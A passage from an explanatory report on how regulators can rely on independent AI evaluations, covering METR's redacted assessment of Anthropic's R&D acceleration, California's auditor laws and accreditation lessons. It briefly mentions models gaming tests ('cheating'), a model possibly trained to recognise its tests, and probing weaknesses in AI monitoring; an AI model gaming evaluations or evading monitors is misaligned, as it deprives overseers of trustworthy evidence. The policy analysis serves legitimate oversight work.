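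Higher levels also require more resources, mainly the time of skilled people on both sides. The 11-week assessment occupied METR's staff and took a lot of time from the two Anthropic researchers who METR thinks know most about measuring this kind of acceleration. A regulator that demanded such depth on every question would soon run out of people, so it has to choose which claims deserve that depth.

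### When a sound finding misleads

An evaluator can be right about everything it examined and still give an official the wrong idea about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an abstraction error, which means treating a part or a simplified picture as enough to judge the whole. They argue that risk comes from the interaction of a company's digital systems, computing hardware and governance, so testing one of these in isolation can't show how risky the company is.

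The most familiar mistake is confusing a model with the product built on it. An evaluator may correctly find that a model can't carry out a long cyberattack when it can only read and write text. If the developer then gives the model a web browser, a memory and the ability to run code, the finding about the model is still true, but the product may be able to do much more.

A regulator can just as easily confuse the models a company sells with all the models it has. Anthropic's information sheet for its Haiku 5.5 model put the recent acceleration in the company's progress at 1.7 times. METR later estimated 1.9. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR explained that its figure was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released. Both numbers may be correct, but an official who wants to know how fast the company is moving needs the second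 one.

A favourable finding also depends on hardware and security. Suppose an evaluator spends a month trying to get past a model's safeguards and fails. If a thief can copy the model from the developer's servers and remove the safeguards, the evaluator's result is little evidence of what the thief could do with it.

Governance is harder to test, and technical evaluators are more likely to leave it out. A monitor might flag 95 percent of an agent's dangerous actions, but this prevents very little if the alerts go to a team with no power to stop the agent. To find this out, an evaluator has to ask who reads the alerts and what happened after the last few.

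An official can guard against all of these by writing down the claim they need to rely on and comparing it with the claim the evaluator tested. If the first is "this company's internal use of AI is under control" and the second is "this model passed these tests", someone still has to supply evidence that the second claim supports the first.

### What a clean report does to the odds

Even when the evaluator tested exactly the right claim, a clean report lowers the chance of danger but does not eliminate it. How much the chance falls depends on how likely the danger seemed beforehand and how good the test is.

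Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a dangerous capability, a prior probability of 10 percent. A test catches the capability 60 percent of the time, perhaps because the evaluators had too few days for thorough elicitation, and correctly passes 95 percent of the safe models. It will therefore miss 40 dangerous models and pass 855 safe ones, giving 895 clean reports. A clean report lowers the chance that a model is dangerous from 10 percent to 40 ÷ 895, or about 4.5 percent.

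In general, if *p* is the prior probability, *d* the share of dangerous models that the test catches and *s* the share of safe models that it passes:

P(dangerous, given a clean report) = p(1 − d) ÷ [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)s]

If the test catches 95 percent of dangerous models, it misses only 5 of them, and a clean report lowers the probability that a model is dangerous to about 0.6 percent. The two reports could be worded identically, but the better test leaves less than a seventh of the risk that the weaker one does.

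Now suppose that half of all bad findings are left out, and the official gets a clean report instead. A developer might have cut the passage or persuaded the evaluator to soften it. The 60 percent test now effectively catches only 30 of the 100 dangerous models. Half of its false alarms disappear too, so 97.5 percent of safe models get clean reports. The probability of danger after a clean report is then about 7.4 percent, only slightly lower than the 10 percent the official started with.

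| Share of dangerous models the test catches | Bad findings that become clean reports | Chance of danger after a clean report |
|---|---|---|
| 60 percent | None | 4.5 percent |
| 95 percent | None | 0.6 percent |
| 60 percent | Half | 7.4 percent |
| 95 percent | Half | 5.6 percent |

A favourable report from the excellent test with suppression is weaker evidence than one from the mediocre test without suppression. A regulator with a limited budget might therefore do better to secure the evaluator's freedom to publish than to pay for a more sensitive test.

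It also matters how the bad findings disappear. If the developer can block a report but can't turn it into a clean one, the clean reports that do appear are as reliable as before and leave a 4.5 percent chance that the model is dangerous. In this example, 30 dangerous models and about 22 safe ones would have no report, so a model whose report never arrived would have about a 57 percent chance of being dangerous, the same as a model with a published bad finding. In practice, evaluations also go unpublished for ordinary reasons, such as a lack of time, so the real figure would be lower. But an official can learn from a missing report only if they know that the evaluation took place, and they would not have known about a company that silently left METR's four-company assessment.

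These numbers are invented, and they ignore the sampling error in any real test. Officials will rarely know *d*, but they can ask the evaluator to estimate it and explain how. The prior matters just as much. If the official initially thinks the danger is as likely as not, perhaps because the previous model came close to the threshold, a clean report from the honest 60 percent test still leaves about a 30 percent probability of danger.

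### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Real reports seldom give a simple pass or fail. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, is worth reading closely because METR had unusually deep access and Anthropic then removed much of what METR had found.

METR examined whether Anthropic's progress had sped up, how much of any speedup was due to AI doing research and development, and whether anything was likely to slow that progress. If AI greatly speeds up AI development, extreme and risky abilities could appear suddenly, and a regulator might have little time to respond.

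METR worked from 12 August to 29 October. Its report gives only a summary of the data it saw, because Anthropic redacted the detailed description. That summary, which Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces (RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI), includes:

- test scores for unreleased models, with sample tasks;
- the computing power that Anthropic used for training, and how efficiently it used it;
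- staff numbers, and which people contributed to which advances;
- internal surveys, counts of code written, and spending on AI agents;
- about 15 interviews with key staff.

The interviews had a broad scope, agreed beforehand, that excluded especially sensitive topics. In a few other cases, Anthropic declined to share information it thought too sensitive.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure was closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It thinks AI is probably causing most of the current acceleration, and it saw no significant bottleneck that would stop progress in the next 12 months. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions disagreement and uncertainty among METR's staff.

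The doubling has the best public support, including a figure that sceptical readers can dispute. METR relied partly on AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores into one scale. Since October 2025, scores on that index have risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR itself cautions that the index favours tasks whose answers are easy to check, and that Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more dramatic. It also gives reasons why it might have underestimated the acceleration, such as signs that some growth rates have gone up again recently.

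The claim that AI caused most of the speed-up is harder to check. METR is confident that faster growth in training computing power, the most obvious rival explanation, was not the cause. According to Infobae, METR estimates, with a lot of uncertainty, that about 80 percent of the current acceleration comes from the use of AI. On a simple reading, Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace without that help. But nobody observed how fast Anthropic would have moved without AI, and other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

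*How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* in The Indian Express reports that, in informal polls, staff using Anthropic's most capable internal model said they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. An evaluator that wanted a sensational report could have led with that figure, but METR treated the polls as very weak evidence. People had answered with little thought, and faster employees don't speed up the whole company by the same amount. A programmer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait just as long for an experiment to finish.

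METR's conclusion about bottlenecks has the least public support. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind it. METR says its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as it got more detailed information, and that it is not confident in its current view. An official planning for 2027 would probably care most about this part of the report but can do almost nothing to check it.

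#### What Anthropic removed

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR says it was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for those conclusions. Anthropic told METR it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers.

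METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to interpret the evidence as a whole. It also says that because readers can't see this evidence, they have to rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal for questions this important.

In the earlier example, Anthropic did not turn an unfavourable finding into a favourable one, since the main conclusions reached readers. Readers did lose the chance to catch any mistakes METR made. If an evaluator misreads ambiguous data, a rival can ordinarily publish a better reading, but here only the people inside the arrangement could do so.

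Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing exactly what was driving the speed-up would be commercially damaging and would show others how to go faster, worsening the risks that worry METR. The second reason is serious, but it is also convenient for Anthropic, because the same redactions protect both the public and the company's lead, and an outsider can't tell how much each motive contributed.

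The report's conclusion is awkward for Anthropic, whose chief executive had called for slower progress while METR was doing the work, but this is only a limited reason to give the report extra credence. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later in November, and investors may well be pleased to hear that the company is improving its product twice as fast as before.

#### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

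A regulator might want to use METR's report to decide whether Anthropic has reached a danger threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic reaches the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress" when overall progress is, or is expected to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Anthropic said in its share-sale prospectus that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted report, thinks Anthropic has already crossed it.

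The public report isn't enough to settle this. The interval for the index runs from 1.5 to 2.8, with the threshold in the middle. The index measures only tasks with checkable answers, whereas the threshold refers to overall progress. The answer also depends on which earlier period counts as the fastest sustained one. The redacted evidence might narrow the range, or it might leave the experts who have seen it just as divided.

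In a companion review published the same day, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on 15 July were low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold. METR had read both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, and it judged that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports. An official with only the public version could not have known this.

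METR's finding of low risk was also only about the July models. By the time the review came out, Anthropic had finished training at least two more internal models, one in August and September and another in September and October, according to The Indian Express. The finding doesn't automatically extend to them. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the assumptions each finding depends on, and that the finding lapse when one of them stops being true. Under that rule, the official would have known to ask for a new assessment when the next model was ready.

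### What to do about withheld evidence

#### A full copy for the regulator

The simplest remedy is to give officials the unredacted report. METR has already submitted one of about 100 pages to Anthropic. Brundage and colleagues think companies should be able to publish redacted audits while giving the full version to their boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. Mowshowitz, following a suggestion by Kelsey Piper, wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full METR report and whatever else the company knows about the speed of its progress.

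McCandlish's argument is much weaker against this remedy, because a confidential copy held by the regulator would give other developers a roadmap only if it leaked. Leaks do happen, so the regulator would need secure storage, a short list of readers and an exemption from freedom of information requests, all ordinary precautions for an agency that handles trade secrets.

METR and Anthropic's researchers were unsure what the evidence meant, and an official without their training would probably be less sure, even with the full report. The report also can't include anything Anthropic never showed METR. A regulator would still be much better off with the full report, because it could hire someone to look for a different interpretation.

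#### A neutral reviewer of redactions

The public would still have only the redacted version, and the developer has an incentive to remove embarrassing facts along with secret ones. A neutral reviewer could read both versions and approve or reject each deletion. Judges do something similar when they privately inspect documents that one side wants to withhold.

METR did part of this job in its review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, which has a section on the redactions in the public version. In November, though, Anthropic was redacting METR's own report. When a developer redacts an evaluator's report, both have a stake in the outcome, so a third person should decide what to redact. METR's right to disclose that its findings depended on redacted material puts some pressure on Anthropic, but it doesn't allow METR to restore the text.

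At present a reader can't tell which of McCandlish's two reasons applies to each redaction, so the reviewer should have to sort the redactions by reason. Information that would help others build dangerous systems may need to stay secret for years. The reviewer could put an expiry date on redactions that only keep valuable information from competitors, since that information loses its value as they catch up.

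A reviewer who looks only at deletions will miss whatever the company left out from the start. One example is an earlier METR review of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section contained no specific redactions that Anthropic asked METR to comment on, but it relied heavily on internal tests and a staff survey that the public could see only in summary. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR did not examine whether leaving that evidence out was appropriate. A company could avoid a strict redaction rule by writing vaguer reports, so the reviewer should also assess important omissions.

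#### A statement of what the redactions change

An evaluator can also tell readers how the missing material affects each conclusion. METR did this more thoroughly than most, with a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. METR says the table and other notes in the report cover every redaction that mattered to its conclusions, though some were hard to describe without revealing what had been redacted.

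This remedy takes little effort, and an official can act on it at once. It would be more useful if evaluators also said what they would have concluded from the public evidence alone. If METR would have said "about twice as fast" from the index scores, an official could rely on that figure with some confidence. If METR would have said nothing about bottlenecks, the official would know that its conclusion about them rests entirely on trust in METR. Officials must also take the evaluator's statement on trust, so it works best when the regulator has a full copy and can check it.

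#### The qualified opinion

Financial auditors have a standard response when a company withholds evidence. If the missing evidence could matter but would affect only a limited part of the accounts, the auditor gives a qualified opinion, stating that the accounts are fair "except for" the possible effects of whatever the auditor couldn't check. If the gap could undermine the accounts as a whole, the auditor disclaims an opinion, which means giving none.

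AI evaluators could copy this almost unchanged. Suppose a developer refuses to show an evaluator how it trained its model. The evaluator might write that the safeguards worked in every test, but that it could not check whether the training had taught the model to recognise those tests. If the developer also refused to supply a version of the model without safeguards, the evaluator might have to disclaim any opinion on what the model can do. Officials would notice standard wording more easily than a caveat deep in a long report.

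A qualified opinion deals with evidence that the evaluator never saw, but METR saw most of the evidence missing from its November report. An auditor who had seen the evidence would give an ordinary opinion, even though investors never see the auditor's working papers. A qualification to METR's report would cover the few items that Anthropic refused to share and the topics that Anthropic kept out of the interviews.

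Investors accept financial audits without seeing the auditors' evidence because auditors need a licence, follow detailed standards, face inspections and can be sued. Very few of these safeguards apply to AI evaluators yet, so a regulator has more reason to insist on seeing the evidence.

Qualified opinions also work because they have consequences. The US Securities and Exchange Commission generally won't accept a listed company's annual accounts if the auditor has qualified the opinion for lack of access, so the company has a strong reason to provide it. An AI developer loses little today if an evaluator complains about access in a footnote. A regulator could change this by treating a disclaimed opinion as if the developer had submitted no evaluation.

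## Who decides which evaluators are competent?

A report that finds no problems is worth little if the evaluator could not have found them. Regulators in other industries rarely judge an evaluator's skill themselves. A food agency, for example, checks whether an accreditation body has assessed a laboratory instead of testing every chemist whose results it uses.

No accreditation body seems to accredit evaluators yet for the hardest frontier work, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a pathogen. California has passed two laws that take first steps towards this, the British government has a plan, and Brundage and colleagues have proposed a programme. All of them borrow from the accreditation of laboratories and inspectors.

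### How a laboratory earns accreditation

A laboratory that wants accreditation to test drinking water for lead applies to an accreditation body, such as the United Kingdom Accreditation Service. It defines its scope, meaning the exact tests it wants recognition for, for example "lead in drinking water, between 1 and 100 micrograms per litre, by this method". The accreditation body publishes the scope with the laboratory's name, so anyone can see that accreditation for lead doesn't extend to bacteria.

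Assessors then check the laboratory's documents for written methods, evidence that each method works, training and calibration records, and rules that stop a big customer from pressuring the analysts.

Next they visit and watch people work. An outside chemist stands beside an analyst during a test, asks why she does each step, then picks an old report and traces it back to the raw readings. If the applicant inspects lifts, the assessor goes along to the lift shaft. These visits catch problems that paperwork may not show, such as an analyst who doesn't know what to do when two readings disagree.

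The laboratory also takes proficiency tests. An organiser sends the same water sample to many laboratories and scores each answer:

z = (laboratory's result − accepted value) ÷ allowed spread

By convention, a score between −2 and 2 passes, a score of 3 or more in either direction fails, and anything in between is a warning. If the accepted value is 10 micrograms and the allowed spread is 1, a laboratory that reports 13.5 scores 3.5 and has to find out what went wrong.

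Once the laboratory has fixed any faults, people who took no part in the assessment decide whether to accredit it. International rules then require assessors to visit at least every two years and to reassess the whole scope of the accreditation at least every five. If the laboratory no longer meets the standard, the accreditation body can suspend it, withdraw its accreditation, or remove individual tests from its scope.

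### What the standards cover

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, publish the rules for this system.

| Standard | Whom it governs | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 17011 | Accreditation bodies | How they assess and monitor applicants, and stay impartial | The technical content of any test |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing and calibration laboratories | Skilled staff, proven methods, margins of error, reporting | Whether the customer asked for the right test |
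| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies | Examining a product, site or process, often with professional judgement | What happens between inspections |
| ISO/IEC 17065 | Bodies that certify products, processes or services | How they evaluate, decide and follow up | What makes the product good enough, which another standard must define |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify AI management systems | Auditors' knowledge of AI, and how they plan and carry out audits | Tests of the model itself |

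ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, is the only one of these standards written for AI, and officials could easily expect too much of it. It governs auditors who check companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI responsibly. They check whether a company assigns responsibility for risks, reviews those risks and corrects its mistakes. A developer could be certified to ISO/IEC 42001 without anyone outside the company trying to break its safeguards.

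The laboratory standard, 17025, fits an evaluator that runs a fixed set of tasks and reports a score. A METR researcher's three-week search for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring was closer to inspection, because it depended on one person's ingenuity. An evaluator that does both kinds of work might need two accreditations.

### California's registry

From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering with the state's Government Operations Agency. The law's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) defines this as an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Checking whether a developer followed the safety framework that SB 53 requires it to write would presumably count. Testing a model's virology capabilities probably wouldn't, because no California law limits those capabilities.

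A draft of the companion bill, SB 813, would also have covered assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final laws leave out such assessments, so METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio may be able to do much of their testing without registering.

Auditors register by submitting documents and don't have to pass an exam. The auditor lists the laws it audits against and any accreditations it holds, and describes its services in up to 500 words. It also submits a standard operating procedure that names the standards it uses and explains any claims it makes for the accuracy of its methods. The agency publishes all this, except trade secrets, but doesn't have to check whether the explanation is sound. It must also publish a notice that registration is not an endorsement.

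The law regulates auditors more once they start work. An auditor can't audit a developer if it has an interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count by itself. It also can't audit a system it helped build, or assign anyone who was responsible for the subject of the audit while employed by the developer in the previous 12 months.

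Nobody working on the audit may seek or accept a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version of the bill also barred auditors from taking such a job for 12 months afterwards. The final version has no such waiting period, so it would let auditors apply to the developer as soon as the audit ends.

The auditor must give the developer a signed report with:

- the scope and results, plus the documentation that supports them;
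- ways to fix each deficiency, where appropriate;
- whether the developer followed its own safety protocols, as far as they fall within the scope;
- the audit's limitations, including material gaps in evidence or access.

The last item resembles the "except for" in a financial auditor's qualified opinion, and it may be the most useful one for an official. But AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to send the report to the state.

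In California, auditors must keep the report and its supporting documentation for at least 10 years, whereas the audit provisions in Illinois set no period for working papers. If someone complains about an auditor, the California agency can obtain the information it reasonably needs to decide whether the auditor broke the law, which may include some of the working papers. This power depends on a complaint and concerns the auditor's conduct, so it is an indirect way to learn about a model. The law also forbids auditors to silence or punish employees who complain, which makes a useful complaint more likely.

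An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration after it has had a chance to correct or contest the problem. The agency can also refer the auditor to the Attorney General.

The law treats licensed accountants as meeting the independence and reporting rules if they follow their own profession's standards, and complaints about them go to the California Board of Accountancy. This is sensible for independence, which accountants have had a long time to work out. But the same exception covers the rule that an audit team must have whatever specialist expertise the job needs. Accountants' own code also requires competence, though an accountancy board may struggle to judge whether a team knew enough about jailbreaks.

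### California's voluntary credential

SB 813 creates a higher tier of auditors, called IVOs, which the agency will designate because they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks and choosing how to measure them. According to the final text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an applicant must submit its qualifications, its proposed benchmarks and methods, and documents that let the agency verify its claims. The agency must at least consider whether the applicant has expert staff, manages conflicts of interest and stays free of the developer's control. An IVO can accept a market-rate fee from the developer, but the fee can't depend on the result.

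This is much stricter than registration but less strict than the process the water laboratory went through. SB 813 doesn't require the agency to watch applicants work, give them proficiency tests or limit each one to a defined scope, so a group that knows biology and a group that knows hacking could get the same title. The agency writes the detailed criteria, so it can probably add all of these requirements.

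The agency also has to write procedures for suspending IVOs. These procedures must take account of misrepresentation, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses and failure to follow appropriate standards. None of these grounds would cover an IVO that followed the rules and still missed a dangerous ability. A broader ground might, conduct that "reasonably calls into question" the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence, but the agency will have to decide whether missing the ability despite following the rules is enough.

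Each IVO must send the agency and the Legislature an annual report on its methods, governance and funding. The report need not include what the IVO found at any developer.

The law is unclear about whether an IVO must do compliance audits. It defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Under another clause, however, an IVO can register without auditing compliance with state law. The agency should settle this early, because a small group that only tests models needs to know whether it can apply.

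#### What an audit does in court

Under the original bill, the Attorney General would have designated private "multistakeholder regulatory organizations" for renewable three-year terms to certify models (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). If a certified model hurt someone, the court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. This would have given developers a strong incentive to seek certification, but an injured person could have lost the case because the certifier made a mistake.

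Legislators dropped that presumption. Under the final law, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. Hiring an IVO therefore doesn't by itself help the developer in court. According to Mondaq, courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor, though the exact meaning is unclear. An audit could also hurt the developer, for example if the developer ignored a flaw the audit identified and that flaw later caused the harm.

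### What the executive order changed

SB 813 takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the office of its author, Sen. Jerry McNerney. But the law gave the agency another year to write the criteria. Nine days after signing both laws, Governor Newsom moved two of the deadlines forward in California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026).

| Step | Date in the law | Date after the order |
|---|---|---|
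| Agency publishes IVO criteria and application rules | 1 January 2028 | 1 May 2027 |
| Agency opens the registry and starts registering auditors | 1 January 2029 | 1 December 2027 |
| Ban on covered audits by unregistered auditors | 1 January 2029 | Unchanged |

For 13 months, auditors will be able to register but won't have to. The order also sets no date for the first IVO designation. Publishing the criteria in May only lets evaluators start preparing applications.

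The new dates in the order are less secure than the older deadlines in the statutes. The order creates no rights that anyone can enforce in court, and Newsom leaves office in January 2027, so his successor could relax it. The statutory deadlines would still apply.

### A British plan and a private proposal

The British government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, from September 2025, weighed certifying individual professionals, certifying their methods and accrediting firms. It favoured starting with professionals, largely because the technical standards needed for the other options were still immature. The government planned to convene a group to write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, which could later support professional certification or registration. It also promised £11 million for new ways of checking AI systems.

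The roadmap covers the whole AI assurance market, including checks on hiring software and medical tools. Most of the people it would certify will never test a frontier model, and a regulator would learn little about those who do from a general certificate.

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier AI developers. It would have tiers and specialty endorsements, so an auditor could be endorsed for information security without expertise in biology. When no single organisation has enough expertise, they suggest forming a consortium or subcontracting. They also want a non-profit "auditor of auditors" with the power to revoke accreditation.

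| Scheme | Who gets the credential | Evidence of skill beforehand | How the holder can lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory accreditation | An organisation, for named tests | Documents, witnessed work, proficiency tests | Failed assessments; it can lose part of its scope |
| AB 1405 registration | Any auditor that files the paperwork | None | Violating the law |
| SB 813 designation | An auditor that meets the agency's criteria | Qualifications and proposed methods, plus whatever the agency adds | Procedures still to come |
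| UK roadmap | Individuals first | A skills framework | Not settled |
| Brundage and colleagues' programme | Auditors, by tier and specialty | Would depend on the tier and specialty | The "auditor of auditors" could revoke it |

### Accrediting a field without agreed methods

The main objection to all of these schemes is that accreditors need to know what good work looks like, and frontier evaluators don't agree on that. According to Citizen Portal, Laura Bennett, representing the California Chamber of Commerce, called an early version of AB 1405 "premature" because AI auditing lacked objective standards, and warned that a registry without them would encourage inconsistent audits. The Chamber has an interest in keeping its members' costs down, but its argument is serious.

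The exercise in which American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same model shows where the objection applies. On the maths problems, a proficiency test would have caught Singapore's faulty set-up. The organiser could have set the accepted result at 96 percent with an allowed spread of one point. Singapore's first result, 89.9 percent, would then have received a proficiency score of about −6 and failed, while its corrected result of 96.2 percent would have passed easily.

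On the reading test, the three teams' scores differed mainly because they prompted the model differently. Nobody could have set an accepted value without deciding how much effort a tester should put into elicitation. An accreditor that used the average would have penalised the Americans for getting more out of the model. METR's time horizon for GPT-5.6 Sol has the same problem because it depends on how METR counts cheating. An assessor could confirm that METR followed its usual rule but not that the rule was right.

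ISO/IEC 17025 lets laboratories use methods they invented if they show that each method suits its purpose. This weakens the objection a little, because evaluators don't all have to use the same test. But a chemist can show that a lead test works by running it on water with a known amount of lead, while an evaluator who claims to measure whether a model could help a terrorist has no known cases to compare with.

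If accreditors can't check skill, they will tend to check what they can, such as version control, signed forms and complaint procedures. A big consultancy has whole departments for this, but a team of six people who are very good at breaking safeguards may have nobody to write a procedures manual.

Accreditation can leave a regulator worse off than picking evaluators at random. Suppose 50 of 100 evaluators are skilled. If a rigorous scheme accredits 45 of the skilled evaluators and 10 of the others, 82 percent of the accredited evaluators are skilled. If a scheme that mostly checks paperwork accredits 45 of the skilled and 30 of the others, the share falls to 60 percent. If the cost of the paperwork also keeps out small groups, so that only 25 skilled evaluators are accredited along with the same 30 others, the share falls to about 45 percent, below the 50 percent in the full pool. These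 numbers are invented, but an agency should worry about this outcome if the smallest groups have the best testers, as they may well in this field.

#### Narrow scopes

Accreditors can start with tasks that have a right answer. An agency could test whether an evaluator runs a known benchmark correctly, protects hazardous material, keeps complete logs and reports its margin of error honestly. It could also test some harder skills by asking the evaluator to find a flaw planted in a model. The credential would list only these tasks.

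Accrediting evaluators only for specific tests seems the best available option, because laboratory accreditation already works this way and it shows what the accreditation doesn't cover. But developers will be tempted to advertise "accredited evaluation" without mentioning which tests the accreditation covers. The questions regulators care about most may also be the last ones it covers.

#### Provisional licences

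An agency could also give a promising evaluator a one-year licence and watch its work before granting a full one. During that year, the evaluator might have to share test records with the agency or work alongside a more experienced team. This suits small groups, which can show skill sooner than they can build an administrative structure. SB 813 sets no term for an IVO's designation, so California's agency may be able to do this.

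A provisional licence only helps if the agency is willing to end it. Because so few evaluators test frontier models, losing one could leave a whole subject with no evaluator, and officials would be under pressure to renew its licence.

#### People before firms

The British approach avoids some of the bias towards large firms, because a skilled tester can earn the same certificate at a six-person group as at a consultancy. An examiner could give candidates a model and watch them test it, which would be a much better test of skill than reading a company's manual.

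A competent tester can still produce a bad evaluation. SecureBio's staff lost a day with OpenAI's Astra model for reasons unrelated to their qualifications. A tester's employer negotiates the time, the access and the right to publish, and its managers may soften a finding to keep a customer. Certifying individual testers is a reasonable start, as long as someone also checks their employer's independence. AB 1405 sets rules on independence for the audits it covers.

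### The breast implants that passed inspection

Even a mature system can approve an inspector that follows procedure but misses a fraud. In the European Union, national authorities designate private companies, called notified bodies, to check high-risk medical devices before they go on sale. TÜV Rheinland, a large German inspection company, had this status when it certified the quality system of Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants.

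PIP told TÜV Rheinland that it used an approved medical silicone, but it filled most of its implants with a cheaper industrial silicone. French inspectors discovered this in March 2010, after reports that unusual numbers of implants were rupturing. By then, an estimated 300,000 or more women worldwide had PIP implants. A French court later sent the company's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

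TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. Former employees described hiding the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. TÜV Rheinland never examined PIP's business records or had the implants tested. Comparing the amount of approved silicone PIP bought with the number of implants it sold would probably have exposed the fraud, but the rules at the time didn't clearly require it. TÜV Rheinland maintained that it had followed the rules and was itself a victim of the deception.

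Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman with PIP implants, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, and her case reached the EU's Court of Justice. In 2017 the court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read business records, but had to take all necessary steps once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. This duty is rather weak when fraud is well hidden, because an inspector who never looks at the records may never find the evidence. The court left liability to national law, and Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim a few months later.

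Other cases went differently. In 2018 France's highest civil court overturned a judgment that had cleared TÜV Rheinland, and in 2021 a Paris appeal court found it negligent. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the German court accepted that a notified body could owe damages to patients and sent the case back to a lower court. The courts took more than a decade to work out how far an official designation protects an inspector that was fooled.

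The EU changed the inspections before the courts settled the lawsuits. In 2013 the European Commission recommended unannounced visits and tightened the supervision of notified bodies. The Medical Device Regulation of 2017 then made surprise visits compulsory at least once every five years, with tests on samples of the product. For the riskiest devices, inspectors must also check, where appropriate, that the materials a company bought match the quantities in its finished products. Experts from the Commission and other member states now join national authorities in assessing a notified body before it is designated.

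The stricter rules led to a shortage of notified bodies. Few had been designated under the new regulation when it took effect in 2021, and manufacturers faced long queues. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of many older devices until 2027 or 2028 to comply. A regulator that suddenly tightened accreditation for AI evaluators could expect a worse shortage, because it would be starting with far fewer evaluators.

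The check on materials would be easy to adapt to AI. An evaluator could compare a developer's computing bills with the training runs it disclosed, or the number of agents on its servers with the number in its monitoring logs. Neither AB 1405 nor SB 813 requires such a comparison or a surprise visit, but California's agency could add both to its criteria for IVOs before May 2027.

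## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

PIP chose and paid its inspector, TÜV Rheinland, as European device makers normally do. That may have had nothing to do with the missed fraud, but even a skilled inspector has reasons not to upset a customer. AI developers also mostly choose their own evaluators, and sometimes pay them. The best evidence on whether this matters comes from a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where auditors reported far more honestly once the factories they audited could no longer choose or pay them.

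### Where bias can come from

A fee can bias an evaluator, but bias from the fee for the current job is the easiest kind to fix. If the developer agrees to the fee beforehand and owes it whatever the result, the evaluator earns nothing extra on that job by being lenient. California and Illinois both forbid fees that depend on the result. The size of the fee also matters because an evaluator that accepts too little may skip the expensive tests.

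An evaluator's hope of being hired again is harder to remove. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) warn in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that an evaluator may come to rely on regular contracts from a single AI company. If one developer supplies 60 percent of an evaluator's income, the evaluator may have to lay people off when that developer leaves, and its staff will know this when they draft the report.

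Access can have the same effect even if the company doesn't pay the evaluator. An accountant who loses a client can look for another, but only a handful of companies build frontier models. An evaluator that falls out with one of them may never see that company's unreleased models again.

Some evaluators' staff own shares in the developers whose models they evaluate. Evaluators recruit from developers, and Koivula and Tlaie point out that people who leave a developer usually can't sell their shares until some time has passed. A researcher could therefore end up testing a model while holding a large stake in the company that wants to release it.

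Other evaluators may hope to work for the developer later, since it can probably pay them more than a nonprofit can. California's AB 1405 lets them apply as soon as the audit ends.

The last source of bias is the shared outlook that worried Goldman. Evaluators read the same papers as developers' safety teams and hire from the same small group of people, and no rule about money will change that.

### How a free choice becomes leverage

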